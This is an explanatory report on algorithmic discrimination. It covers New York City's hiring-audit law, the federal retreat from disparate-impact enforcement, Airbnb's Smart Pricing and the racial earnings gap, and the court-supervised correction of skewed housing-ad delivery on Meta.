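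Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may have been complying, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. The city's rules interpret this narrowly, so that a tool counts only if its score is the only factor, outweighs every other factor, or overrides a human conclusion. An employer whose recruiters look at a score along with the résumé can decide that it doesn't need an audit, and outsiders cannot check. An employer with an embarrassing ratio has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

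The fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but the city has done little to find violations. An audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 found that the responsible city department relied mostly on complaints and had received two in two years. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. State auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools never reached the department.

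Relying on complaints works especially badly for this law, because applicants who never learn that software graded them don't know to complain, and the employers most likely to be breaking the law are the ones that haven't told them. Better enforcement would help, but the city would also have to give employers less discretion to decide whether the law covers them. For instance, it could require employers that use such software to file a statement even when they think they are exempt.

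### The federal retreat from disparate impact

While New York was asking employers to measure disparities, the federal government was giving up the legal theory that made those measurements important. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Other agencies followed:

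| Date | Field | Change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Programs that receive federal money | The Justice Department drops disparate impact from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act |
| January 2026 | Housing | The housing department proposes removing its disparate-impact rules and leaving the question to courts |
| June 2026 | Employment | The Justice Department declares the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional |
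| July 2026 | Health and education | The two departments drop disparate impact from their Title VI rules |
| July 2026 | Credit | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule removing disparate impact takes effect |

These changes differ in legal force. Title VI does not mention disparate impact, so agencies that had added it by regulation could remove it. In housing, the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself covers disparate impact, and a regulator cannot repeal that decision. In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

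The EEOC has reversed its position. In April 2024 it filed a brief supporting Mobley's argument that the law could cover Workday. Its June 2026 enforcement plan prioritizes intentional discrimination over disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed ending employers' reports on the demographic makeup of their workforces. It also plans to rescind its part of the 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. By October it had sent a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC had planned to finish by November 2026, with the change taking effect in January 2027. The agency says this would not bind the other agencies that use the guidelines, according to the National Law Review, so one federal agency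 could keep applying a test that another has abandoned.

### The argument over Title VII

The fullest case against the old approach is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a June 9 memo from the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law. The office argues that almost every hiring requirement has unequal results for some group, so if unequal results alone can make an employer liable, the employer has a reason to choose people by race to avoid liability. It also argues that because the government may not discriminate by race itself, it may not push private companies to do so.

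The office reads Congress's law narrowly, as a way to detect hidden intentional discrimination, but does not conclude that it is void. It sets three conditions. A hiring practice is acceptable if it is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and the office presumes that tests and background checks qualify. A plaintiff must show that the particular practice caused the disparity. The plaintiff must also offer an alternative that would work equally well, including on cost, and the employer wins if that is reasonably debatable.

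Few claims against hiring software would succeed under these conditions. Comparing the skills in a résumé with those in a job posting is plainly rational. Proving causation requires data that employers and vendors hold. The last condition may be the hardest to meet, because a less discriminatory model is often slightly less accurate than the original, as Upstart's monitor found in lending.

Former EEOC leaders, including two former chairs, published a reply on July 1, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarizes. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, wording that does not mention motive. They accuse the Justice Department of relying on an opinion by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined, and of offering no evidence that the law pushes employers to make decisions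 based on race. They also call disparate impact one of the few protections that make employers check whether automated tools create unjustified barriers.

The Justice Department's worry about incentives is reasonable when an employer can close a gap only by treating applicants differently by race. It applies much less when the employer can drop a requirement that doesn't predict performance. In the 1971 case that established disparate impact, a power company required high school diplomas and intelligence-test scores that were not significantly related to the work. Removing such a rule opens the job to capable people of every race. But somebody has to check which requirements predict performance, and the department's memo removes most of the legal pressure to do so. The department has a stronger case when it complains that the old guidelines are burdensome. They list 34 essential items of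 documentation for one common type of validation study, which is a lot to ask of a small employer. Simpler rules could have fixed that without presuming that every test is job-related.

The memo does not bind courts or private plaintiffs, so Mobley's race claim can continue. The memo's reasoning threatens his age claim less, because the office expressly leaves age aside. The Constitution treats classifications by age far less strictly than those by race.

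### States going the other way

Several states have strengthened the protections that federal agencies are dropping. New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, which lenders are challenging in court, also covers employment. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating, even if they didn't intend it. Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut have not been able to cite their use of AI as a defense against a discrimination claim, Mills reports. Mobley's lawsuit also includes claims under California law, which Lin allowed to proceed in June 2026 because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

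Supporters of the state rules argue that applicants need protection from harmful tools whether or not anyone meant harm, and that intent is nearly impossible to prove when a model has learned its criteria from data. Opponents share the Justice Department's worry about choices based on race, and add that a company hiring nationwide will face conflicting demands.

The June memo makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep checking their own hiring tools for unintentional bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). An employer that finds a racial gap and adjusts its software may have to explain to federal officials why it considered race. If it stops checking, it can still lose a case brought by a private plaintiff or a state agency, and it will have no validation study to use in its defense. The safest course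 is probably to test whether each requirement predicts job performance and drop, for all applicants, the ones that don't, because an employer can justify that change without mentioning race.

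## Airbnb's pricing tool: a smaller gap among adopters, a wider gap overall

In November 2015, Airbnb introduced Smart Pricing, an algorithm that hosts can choose to let set their prices. Hosts who used it earned more, and among them, Black hosts gained more than white hosts. But Black hosts were much less likely to use it, and over the next two years the overall earnings gap between white and Black hosts grew.

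### What the tool does

A host who switches on Smart Pricing chooses a minimum nightly rate. The tool then sets each night's price based on the season, the listing's reviews and booking history, the time left before that night, and local demand, according to Tech Brew's *How Airbnb failed its own anti-discrimination team* (2021). Airbnb told Tech Brew that it created the tool partly to reduce the earnings gap between white and Black hosts.

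Many hosts need help with pricing. *Understanding Guest Preferences and Optimizing* (2024), a paper from Airbnb, points out that every home is different, some hosts have little experience, and bookings may be too rare to show whether a price is right. Hosts who look up similar listings for a particular night see only the ones that nobody has booked, as Carla Pellicano, who worked on Airbnb's pricing tools, told the design studio Upstatement, and those prices may be too high.

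### Comparing users with non-users

The main study of the tool's effects is *Can an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?* (2021), by Zhang, Mehta, Singh and Srinivasan. They drew a random sample of listings in seven US cities, including New York, Los Angeles and Austin, and followed 9,396 of them from July 2015 to August 2017. Hosts of 2,118 listings used Smart Pricing at some point. Because Airbnb does not publish hosts' race, the researchers trained image-recognition software to infer it from profile photos.

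Revenue was already growing faster for hosts who adopted the tool before they switched it on, so a simple comparison with non-adopters would be misleading. *Web Appendix for Can an AI Algorithm Mitigate Racial Economic Inequality?* describes how the researchers corrected for this. They estimated each host's probability of adopting the tool from dozens of facts about the host, home and neighborhood, then gave more weight to hosts who had made an unlikely choice. For example, an adopter with a 20% chance of adopting counts as five listings. The weighting makes the two groups similar on the recorded facts.

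They then compared changes in revenue over time. If users' daily revenue rises from $70 to $80 while similar non-users' revenue rises from $70 to $74, the estimated effect is $6. After weighting, the two groups' revenue trends before adoption did not differ significantly.

The tool lowered the average nightly rate by 5.7% and raised average daily revenue by 8.6%, because the extra bookings more than made up for the lower price. It cut rates by about $6 in the busier months and by a further $11 in each city's three quietest months, when hosts setting their own prices had not lowered them enough.

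Before the tool arrived, white hosts earned $12.16 a day more than Black hosts with similar homes in similar places. The two groups charged about the same, but guests booked Black hosts' listings less often, by about 10 nights in every 100 available. Adoption changed this considerably:

| After adopting the tool | White hosts | Black hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra nights booked per 100 available, in busier months | 6 | 14 |
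| Extra daily revenue | $5.22 | $13.92 |

The revenue figures come from the Rotman School of Management, where Mehta teaches. Among hosts who adopted the tool, Black hosts gained $8.70 more than white hosts, which closed 71% of the revenue gap between them and left about $3.50.

The tool cut both groups' prices by similar amounts, but bookings rose more for Black hosts, which suggests that demand for their listings responds more to price. In an article for the Rotman School of Management, Mehta gives a different reason to expect a pricing tool to help Black hosts. If they have less access to education and other resources, they may find it harder to work out the best price.

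### How unequal adoption can widen a gap

A tool can narrow a gap among its users and widen it among everyone. In this invented example, the tool helps each Black host who uses it more than each white host, but fewer Black hosts use it:

| | White hosts | Black hosts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily revenue without the tool | $80.00 | $60.00 | $20.00 |
| Daily revenue of hosts who use it | $85.00 | $68.00 | $17.00 |
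| Share of hosts who use it | 50% | 20% | |
| Average daily revenue of all hosts | $82.50 | $61.60 | $20.90 |

Half of the white hosts gain $5, which raises the white average by $2.50. A fifth of the Black hosts gain $8, which raises the Black average by only $1.60. In general, if the tool affects only the people who use it:

**Change in the overall gap = (white adoption rate × white gain) − (Black adoption rate × Black gain)**

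The gap would shrink in this example only if more than 31% of Black hosts used the tool. The software doesn't treat anyone differently by race, and an audit of its prices would find no disparity.

Black hosts were 41% less likely than white hosts to adopt the tool. Tech Brew reports that white hosts earned $19.80 a day more than Black hosts before Airbnb introduced it and $23.70 more afterward. Both gaps are larger than $12.16 because they include differences in homes and neighborhoods.

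But low adoption alone cannot explain this increase. In the study's sample, white hosts used the tool for about 24% of their listings and Black hosts for about 15%. Multiplying these shares by the estimated gains gives an average gain of about $1.25 for white hosts and $2.10 for Black hosts, so the tool's direct effect would have narrowed the overall gap by a little under a dollar. Since the gap grew by $3.90, something else must have widened it by more than $4.50.

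Competition may partly explain the wider overall gap. Hosts who cut their prices may take guests from those who don't, and Black hosts were less likely to cut theirs. If demand for their listings also responds more to price, they would lose more bookings to cheaper listings nearby. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the tool became less useful to its users as more listings nearby adopted it and found no significant effect, but this test doesn't measure what non-users lost. The market also changed in other ways over these two years, and comparing averages before and after cannot separate those changes from the tool's effect.

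There is better evidence that unequal adoption was a missed opportunity to narrow the gap. If Black hosts had adopted the tool at the white rate and gained the same amount each, the direct effect would have narrowed the overall gap by about $2 a day.

### One price for hosts with different demand

Smart Pricing's recommendations do not depend on the host's race, and the researchers argue that this may make them less suitable, especially for Black hosts. Suppose 90 white hosts and 10 Black hosts offer identical rooms, which are certain to be booked at a price of zero. Each extra dollar lowers a white host's chance of a booking by 0.5 percentage points and a Black host's by 0.625 points. A tool that must set one price for all the rooms to maximize the hosts' total revenue will choose about $98.

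| | White hosts | Black hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Price that maximizes the group's revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Average revenue per night at that price | $50.00 | $40.00 |
| Average revenue per night at $98 | $49.98 | $37.98 |

Setting the same price for both groups costs white hosts 2 cents a night and Black hosts about $2, because white hosts make up most of the market and the tool mostly fits the demand for their listings. Zhang told INFORMS, the society that publishes the journal, that letting the tool use race could raise both groups' revenue. Lending rules that ignore protected attributes can fail a disadvantaged group in a similar way.

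The remedy is uncomfortable, though, because it would mean advising Black hosts to charge $20 less than white hosts for the same room, and they would still earn less. If demand differs because some guests discriminate, the tool would adapt to the discrimination instead of reducing it. Black hosts would also have to host more guests to earn the extra money.

### The price Airbnb wants and the price a host wants

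Airbnb takes a percentage of each booking, so it earns more when a host's revenue rises. A host also has to clean, replace worn-out things, answer messages and give up other uses of the room. Suppose each booked night costs the host $40, and use the white hosts' demand from the last example. Over 100 nights, ignoring Airbnb's fees:

| Nightly price | Nights booked | Revenue | Host's costs | Host's profit |
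|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50 | $5,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| $120 | 40 | $4,800 | $1,600 | $3,200 |

A price of $100 is better for Airbnb, but $120 is better for the host. Hosting costs can also undo the benefit of race-specific pricing. A Black host who lowers the price from $98 to $80 would take in about $200 more over 100 nights but spend $450 more on hosting.

Huang (2021), in *Pricing Frictions and Platform Remedies*, estimated these costs for San Francisco listings. The median cost was $37 a night, mostly reflecting hosts' time, compared with a median price of $150. A quarter of listings had costs above $64. Huang then simulated a market in which Airbnb set every price to maximize each host's revenue. Prices fell, guests and Airbnb gained, and most hosts were worse off than when they set prices themselves.

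This doesn't contradict the gains Zhang and colleagues found, since their adopters chose to use the tool. At Huang's median cost, the extra bookings would have cost white adopters about $2.40 of their additional $5.22 a day and Black adopters about $5.20 of their $13.92. Most adopters probably still gained, but hosts with high costs had good reason to leave the tool off. Huang also cites an experiment on a car-rental platform where a switch to centrally set prices raised revenue but led many owners to leave or stop offering their cars.

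A platform could also want prices that are too high for guests. When one Airbnb host cuts her price, some of her new guests would otherwise have stayed with another Airbnb host, so Airbnb gains less from the price cut than she does. A tool that maximized commission across the whole platform would therefore keep prices up. Hanazawa (2025), in *Welfare Effects of Self-Preferencing by a Platform*, simulated such a tool with 2024 data from Tokyo. Prices for hosts who used it rose to as much as 1.5 times the original. Airbnb's commission increased by an average of 38%, while total welfare (the combined gains of guests, hosts, hotels and Airbnb) fell by 5%.

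This is a hypothetical case. Airbnb says that its tool aims to maximize the individual host's revenue, and Hanazawa uses that as the baseline. Hanazawa had to guess which hosts used Smart Pricing, and counted those with cheap listings and prices that changed daily. The study also leaves out benefits such as better forecasts of demand. Still, the result shows how much money Airbnb might make by changing an objective that hosts cannot inspect.

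### Why so few hosts use it

Only 22% of hosts in Zhang and colleagues' data used Smart Pricing, and the share was the same in Foroughifar and Mehta's (2024) data, according to Hanazawa. On a forum for Airbnb hosts, supporters of the tool liked the time it saved. Opponents distrusted the algorithm or Airbnb's motives, or thought the tool's prices were too low. Huang's results suggest that the complaint about low prices is often justified.

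Most hosts who refuse the tool don't price carefully without it. Huang estimates that about 15% of San Francisco listings had fully flexible prices, probably set by some algorithm. Another 35% had hosts who could adjust prices as a date approached but found it too much trouble to do often. The hosts of the remaining half seemed to find pricing too complicated. When Airbnb added an automatic last-minute discount in 2019, most hosts still didn't vary their prices. *Costly Price Adjustment and Automated Pricing* (2021) put the cost of adjusting a price in New York at 0.9% to 2.2% of the list price, and estimated that automation would raise the platform's revenue by 4.8%.

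When the study came out, it was still unclear why Black hosts used the tool less (Tech Brew, 2021). Distrust of Airbnb is one possible reason. Black hosts in the most educated quarter of neighborhoods were the least likely to adopt the tool.

### How far to trust the racial comparison

The finding that Black hosts gained more rests on just 150 Black adopters, and the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Weighting the whole sample gave a difference in gains of $8.70. When the researchers instead matched each adopter with similar non-adopters, only 97 Black adopters remained, and the difference fell to $4.90 and was no longer statistically significant. A third method, which built an artificial comparison group for the adopters from the full sample, gave a significant difference of $7.58.

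Weighting also cannot correct for unrecorded traits, such as how much effort a host was about to put into the business. The average probability of adoption was 19.5%. Unrecorded traits that shifted it by 3.4 percentage points could be enough to erase the racial difference, while erasing the average gain from the tool would take a shift of 8.3 points.

The software that inferred race was 92.5% accurate on test photos. Black hosts were about a tenth of the sample, so even a low error rate among other hosts could put a noticeable number of them in the wrong group. Such errors would tend to blur real differences between groups. The researchers also dropped listings without a usable face photo, and hosts who avoid showing their faces may differ from those who don't.

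The revenue data are also partly estimated. From December 2015, the data company AirDNA could see that a night was unavailable but not whether a guest had booked it or the host had blocked it, so it used its own algorithm to estimate which nights were booked. AirDNA reported an error of at most 5%, which the researchers could not check. The price data do not have this problem. The findings also come from the tool's first two years in seven large cities, and Airbnb may have changed the tool since.

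### Remedies and who would pay for them

The simplest remedy is for Airbnb to persuade more Black hosts to use the tool, as Zhang suggested to managers in a Carnegie Mellon University summary. Airbnb would recover some of the cost by earning more in commissions. The web appendix recommends starting with the second most educated quarter of neighborhoods, where Black adopters gained about $24 a day. The gain in the most educated quarter was not statistically significant. But hosts would have more work, and some competitors would lose bookings. A campaign should therefore show each host their estimated profit after costs, so that those with high costs can decline.

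Changing the algorithm would be harder. The researchers believe that US law prevents Airbnb from using race directly, so they suggest adding characteristics that correlate with it, such as neighborhood education levels and the number of listings a host has. These predict race only weakly, so the benefit would be smaller. The researchers also warn that using them could itself create a disparate impact.

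Huang proposes instead that Airbnb decide how prices vary between nights and the host set the base price. A host with high costs could then choose a higher base and still charge more during a festival and less on a quiet Tuesday. In Huang's simulations, this brought guests, hosts and Airbnb close to the result they would get if pricing were effortless. Airbnb would give up some control over price levels. Huang also finds that the company has little financial reason to fix hosts' pricing problems, because guests and some hosts would get most of the benefit.

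Airbnb could also have found the adoption gap itself. In 2020 it launched Project Lighthouse, a system for measuring racial disparities on the platform while protecting privacy, but it had not used the system to check Smart Pricing when the outside researchers published their results. Its anti-discrimination team had five full-time members in 2021. Tech Brew estimated that a team of 15 would cost about $3.8 million, or 0.32% of Airbnb's 2020 marketing budget. Airbnb replied that it was committed to the team and was hiring. It also said the number of active US listings using Smart Pricing had grown by more than 50% in three years, and that it planned to examine how use of the tool varied by perceived race.

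On August 6, 2026, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, announced a new AI pricing model. Rental Scale-Up's *Airbnb Is Building Its Own AI Pricing Model* (2026) reports that it will recommend a nightly price based on hotel rates, other Airbnb listings, local events and how far ahead guests book, and that hosts will be able to accept the price with one tap. Airbnb gave no launch date. One-tap acceptance would help hosts who find pricing tedious or confusing, but Airbnb did not list hosts' own costs among the inputs.

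## Housing and job ads on Facebook: skewed delivery and the court-supervised remedy

Airbnb hosts could choose to switch on Smart Pricing, but a Facebook user who never sees an ad for a job or an apartment usually doesn't know she missed it. The employer or landlord who paid for the ad may not know either. In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to correct racial and gender skews in the delivery of US housing ads under court supervision. The correction worked by the agreement's own measure, but an outside audit found that the corrected ads reached fewer people for the same money.

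### How a neutral ad reaches an unequal audience

An advertiser targets an ad by choosing who is eligible to see it, such as everyone living near Raleigh. Facebook then decides which of those people see it, a step called delivery. ProPublica reported in 2016 that Facebook let advertisers exclude users by race when targeting ads. Delivery can be skewed even when the advertiser excludes nobody.

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, studied a field test of an ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and math. The ad was explicitly meant to reach men and women equally, but fewer women than men saw it because showing ads to young women costs more. Many advertisers want to reach this group, especially women aged 25 to 34, according to a summary by the Lazaridis Institute, and that demand raises the price. An algorithm that looks for the cheapest viewers will therefore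 spend more of the budget on men. *Algorithmic Bias?* reports the same pattern on other major digital platforms.

The price comes from an auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how it works. Whenever Meta has a chance to show someone an ad, its software compares all the ads aimed at that person by their total value:

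**Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score**

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a viewer will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. The quality score rates the ad's image and text. Advertisers usually set only a budget. Meta uses software to bid for each viewer and doesn't tell advertisers the individual bids.

In this invented example, two job ads each bid $1 per click and have a quality score worth $2 per 1,000 showings.

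| Ad and viewers | Predicted clicks | Ad's total value | Best rival's total value | Does the ad win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science careers, men | 10 | $12 | $9 | Yes |
| Science careers, women | 10 | $12 | $15 | No |
| Mechanic's job, men | 12 | $14 | $11 | Yes |
| Mechanic's job, women | 8 | $10 | $11 | No |

Women are just as likely as men to click on the science ad, but a cosmetics company outbids it for female viewers. The science advertiser would have to bid more than $1.30 per click to win. The mechanic's ad faces the same competition for both groups and loses among women because the software predicts that fewer of them will click. Real auctions are less all-or-nothing because the competing ads change from one viewer to the next, but small differences can still add up to a skewed audience.

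In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) showed that an ad's content and the size of its budget each contributed significantly to skewed delivery on Facebook. They ran paired ads with the same targeting, so that differences in who saw the ads would come from the platform's choices and not the advertiser's.

An advertiser's budget can affect who sees an ad, because only so many people are cheap to reach. Suppose an ad can reach 2,000 men at $8 per thousand and 2,000 women at $12 per thousand, and the software always buys the cheapest showings first. A $16 budget would reach all of the men and none of the women, while a $40 budget would reach everyone. A small employer could therefore get a more skewed audience than a large one that placed the same ad.

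An employer who notices the skew can't easily correct it. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) explains that in the United States, Canada and some European countries, Meta forbids advertisers to target housing, job or credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code. The ban stops employers from excluding women, but it also stops them from buying extra showings to women whom the auction has left out.

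Meta could argue that its click predictions spare people ads they don't want and get advertisers more responses for their money. That defense is reasonable for shampoo ads but weaker for job and housing ads, because past clicks partly reflect which jobs women have held and which ads they have seen. If the software rarely shows women ads for mechanics, it gets little data showing that some of them would click. The defense doesn't apply to the science careers example, because the women in it are as interested as the men.

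### The settlement

The federal case began in August 2018, when an official at the Department of Housing and Urban Development filed a complaint. The government and Meta spent years negotiating. On June 21, 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and filed its *Settlement Agreement* (2022) the same day.

The government made three main allegations, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* sets out:

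- Meta encouraged advertisers to choose their audiences by race, sex and other protected characteristics.
- A tool called Lookalike Audience, later Special Ad Audience, used such characteristics to find people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers.
- The delivery algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics to decide who in the target audience would see a housing ad.

The department alleged both disparate treatment, because Meta classified users by protected characteristics, and disparate impact, because its algorithms affected groups differently. The case was the department's first against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act.

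Meta denied wrongdoing but paid a $115,054 penalty, which was the legal maximum but tiny for a company of its size. It also stopped using the lookalike tool for housing ads. Meta had already modified that tool under a settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, but a later outside study still found demographic bias in the audiences it produced, as Imana and colleagues note.

The settlement's most important term required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to make the people who see a housing ad more like the people eligible to see it. The government kept some leverage while Meta built the system, because the settlement would have lapsed and the case could have gone to court if the two sides hadn't agreed on numerical targets by the end of 2022. They announced an agreement on January 9, 2023, and Meta switched the system on for US housing ads. By October 2023, Meta had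 voluntarily extended the VRS to US job and credit ads, according to Austin.

### Variance and coverage

The VRS compares two sets of shares. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the ads, from any advertiser, that Meta showed to the eligible audience in the previous 30 days. Its delivery ratio is its share of the showings of this particular ad. The settlement then defines variance as:

**Variance = ½ × sum over all groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|**

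Variance here means the smallest share of an ad's showings that would have to move from one group to another for the ad to match its baseline. The term has a different meaning in statistics.

Suppose 500 men and 500 women are eligible for an apartment ad. Over the past month Meta showed each man 100 ads and each woman 150, so the men received 50,000 and the women 75,000. The eligible ratios are 40% for men and 60% for women. If 55% of the apartment ad's showings go to men and 45% to women, the variance is:

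½ × (|0.40 − 0.55| + |0.60 − 0.45|) = 0.15

For every 1,000 showings, 150 would have to move from men to women.

The baseline resembles demographic parity because it ignores who is looking for an apartment. But it gives more weight to people who see more ads, so a group that uses Facebook less, or that Meta's software has shown fewer ads in the past, gets a smaller share of the housing ads too. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, Ebadolahi (2025) argues that a fairness goal should not depend on past delivery.

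The system calculates variance separately for gender and for estimated race, which has four categories: African American, Hispanic, white and other. Gender comes from users' profiles. Meta estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes, using a standard method based on census data.

Meta did not have to balance every ad. The targets set a minimum coverage, which is the percentage of housing ads in each four-month period whose variance falls within a limit:

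| Showings the ad received | Race variance within 5% | Race variance within 10% | Gender variance within 5% | Gender variance within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 | 56.8% | 80.1% | 78.3% | 90.2% |
| At least 1,000 | 61.0% | 81.0% | 84.5% | 91.7% |

A 10% limit still allows large relative gaps for small groups. If Black users have an eligible ratio of 12% but receive 2% of an ad's showings, with the other 10 points going to white users, the variance is exactly 10% and the ad passes. Black users then get one-sixth of their baseline share, a gap that would easily fail the four-fifths rule for hiring.

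Checking race and gender separately can also fail to detect that an ad has missed a whole group. Suppose the eligible audience is split equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. If Facebook divides an ad's showings equally between Black men and white women, each race and each gender gets half. Both variances are zero, but no Black woman has seen the ad. Ebadolahi points out that the VRS does not cover such combinations, or characteristics such as disability and national origin.

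### Changing the bids without seeing race

After Meta has shown an ad to enough people, the VRS measures the ad's variance and begins to adjust its bids with a multiplier, which raises the bid for some viewers and lowers it for others. In the science careers example, a multiplier of 1.4 would raise the ad's total value among women from $12 to $16, enough to beat the rival's $15.

The software that sets the multiplier receives a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest group-level measurement of variance, but not an individual's race or gender. It predicts whether a higher or lower bid is more likely to reduce the variance. The system keeps measuring the variance and adjusting bids throughout the campaign.

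This separation protects privacy and lets Meta answer the charge that it treats individuals differently by race. But the system works only if the summary contains information related to race and gender. Like the attribute-blind lender in the section on consumer loans, it must treat people according to how closely they resemble members of a group. A woman whose Facebook activity looks more like that of most men might get a lower bid when the system is trying to reach more women. Nobody outside Meta can check how often this happens.

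Meta also adds random noise to its counts of how many people in each group saw an ad, so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race from the totals. It has not disclosed how much noise it adds. Imana and colleagues doubt that the benefit of this protection outweighs its drawbacks, because the method for estimating race is public and anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can apply it. Meta could also attribute a discrepancy in an outsider's test to the noise.

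The official checks were narrow. The consulting firm Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and paid with the U.S. Department of Justice's consent, recalculated the variance and coverage from figures Meta supplied. It had no direct access to Meta's internal data, ran no test ads and received no information about costs. It issued five reports through 2024, according to the department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Austin says the first two confirmed that Meta had met its targets.

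### The outside audit

Imana and colleagues tested the VRS by running each ad twice, once with it and once without. They could not do this with real housing ads, because Meta requires advertisers to label them, and the label switches the VRS on. Instead, they used other kinds of ads and labeled one copy of each as housing.

They chose six ads. They expected Facebook to show one, for a hair product, mostly to Black women and another, for golf, mostly to white men. Of the other four, two promoted universities, one promoted insurance and one promoted a financial product. From North Carolina's public voter records, they built lists of 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Facebook does not report the race of people who see an ad, so for the race tests they took Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others. They could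 then infer a viewer's race from the viewer's location.

Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and was shown about 1,500 times on average. The two copies in a pair used different lists so that they would not bid against each other. The researchers tested six ads separately for race and gender and ran each test three times on different lists, for a total of 36 pairs.

| | Without the VRS | With the VRS |
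|---|---|---|
| Race tests with variance below 10% | 0 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Race tests with variance below 5% | 0 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Average number of people reached | | 9.8% lower |
| Average cost per person reached | | 12.0% higher |

The VRS clearly reduced racial skew. It had less gender skew to correct, because variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 gender tests without it. It still reduced variance further in some of those tests.

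The drop in reach and the rise in cost are largely the same effect, because if $20 reaches 9.8% fewer people, each person costs about 11% more. The advertiser pays the same for a smaller audience, and some people miss an ad they would otherwise have seen. Meta still collects the $20 as long as it spends the whole budget, so the correction costs it nothing directly, though it could lose money later if advertisers moved elsewhere.

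Imana and colleagues found that in four of the six pairs for the hair-product ad, the VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups, which is leveling down. In a fifth pair, one group lost a substantial number of viewers without a corresponding gain in the other. The researchers miscalculated these figures for men in the published version of the study and later corrected them without changing their conclusions.

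Some loss of reach is expected when the VRS moves spending to people who are more expensive to advertise to. For example, if a thousand showings cost $8 for men and $12 for women, moving $24 from men to women buys 2,000 showings instead of 3,000. But the shift should still give the underserved group more showings. When both groups lose viewers, the regulator can't justify the loss by saying that the ads now reach more of the people Facebook used to miss.

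### Weaker results for jobs and credit

Meta said that the same system would make the delivery of job and credit ads more equitable, but it had no legal duty to meet the housing targets for them. To compare the categories, Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad under different labels:

| Label | Share of showings that went to Black users |
|---|---|
| None (no VRS) | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
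| Housing | 43–44% |

The researchers estimated the baseline at 42%. When they labeled the ad as a job or credit ad, its delivery stayed more than 10 percentage points from that baseline, close to the result with no correction. They conclude that Meta applied looser standards where the court was not supervising it.

That conclusion fits the data, but the comparison used only one ad and three audiences. A larger test with actual job ads would be more convincing. Meta could also settle the question by publishing its variance and coverage figures for jobs and credit, as the researchers recommend. In January 2025 the company replaced the credit category with a broader one for financial products and services, according to Meta's *Ads and Commerce*.

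### What the audit could not measure

Outsiders don't know an ad's true eligible ratio because they lack Meta's records of past showings. Imana and colleagues estimated it by averaging the delivery ratios of their own VRS ads. This is partly circular, since ads will tend to be close to their own average. Still, six very different ads, including one for hair products and one for golf, had similar racial shares once the VRS was on. Their average of 42% Black was also close to a separate estimate of the available audience, which was about 43% Black because Meta found accounts for more of the white voters on the lists than the Black ones.

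The two lists in each pair may have faced different competition from other advertisers. Repeating the tests on three sets of lists reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The researchers also did not reverse the locations they used for Black and white voters, a check that would have doubled their costs, because an earlier study had found that reversing them made little difference.

The audit covered one state, two racial groups and small campaigns that lasted a day. The VRS took a few hours to start working, so its effects could be larger in a campaign that runs for weeks. The loss of reach could also differ for a landlord who spends $20,000. These limits cast little doubt on the finding that the VRS reduced racial variance in these tests, but the 9.8% loss of reach is not a reliable estimate for all housing ads.

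### Three gaps in the agreement

The settlement measures variance by impressions, which are individual showings of an ad, rather than by the number of different people who see it. If Facebook shows an apartment ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each gender has half of the impressions. With a baseline of 50% for each, the variance is zero, even though 100 men and only one woman saw the ad. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring variance by the number of people reached.

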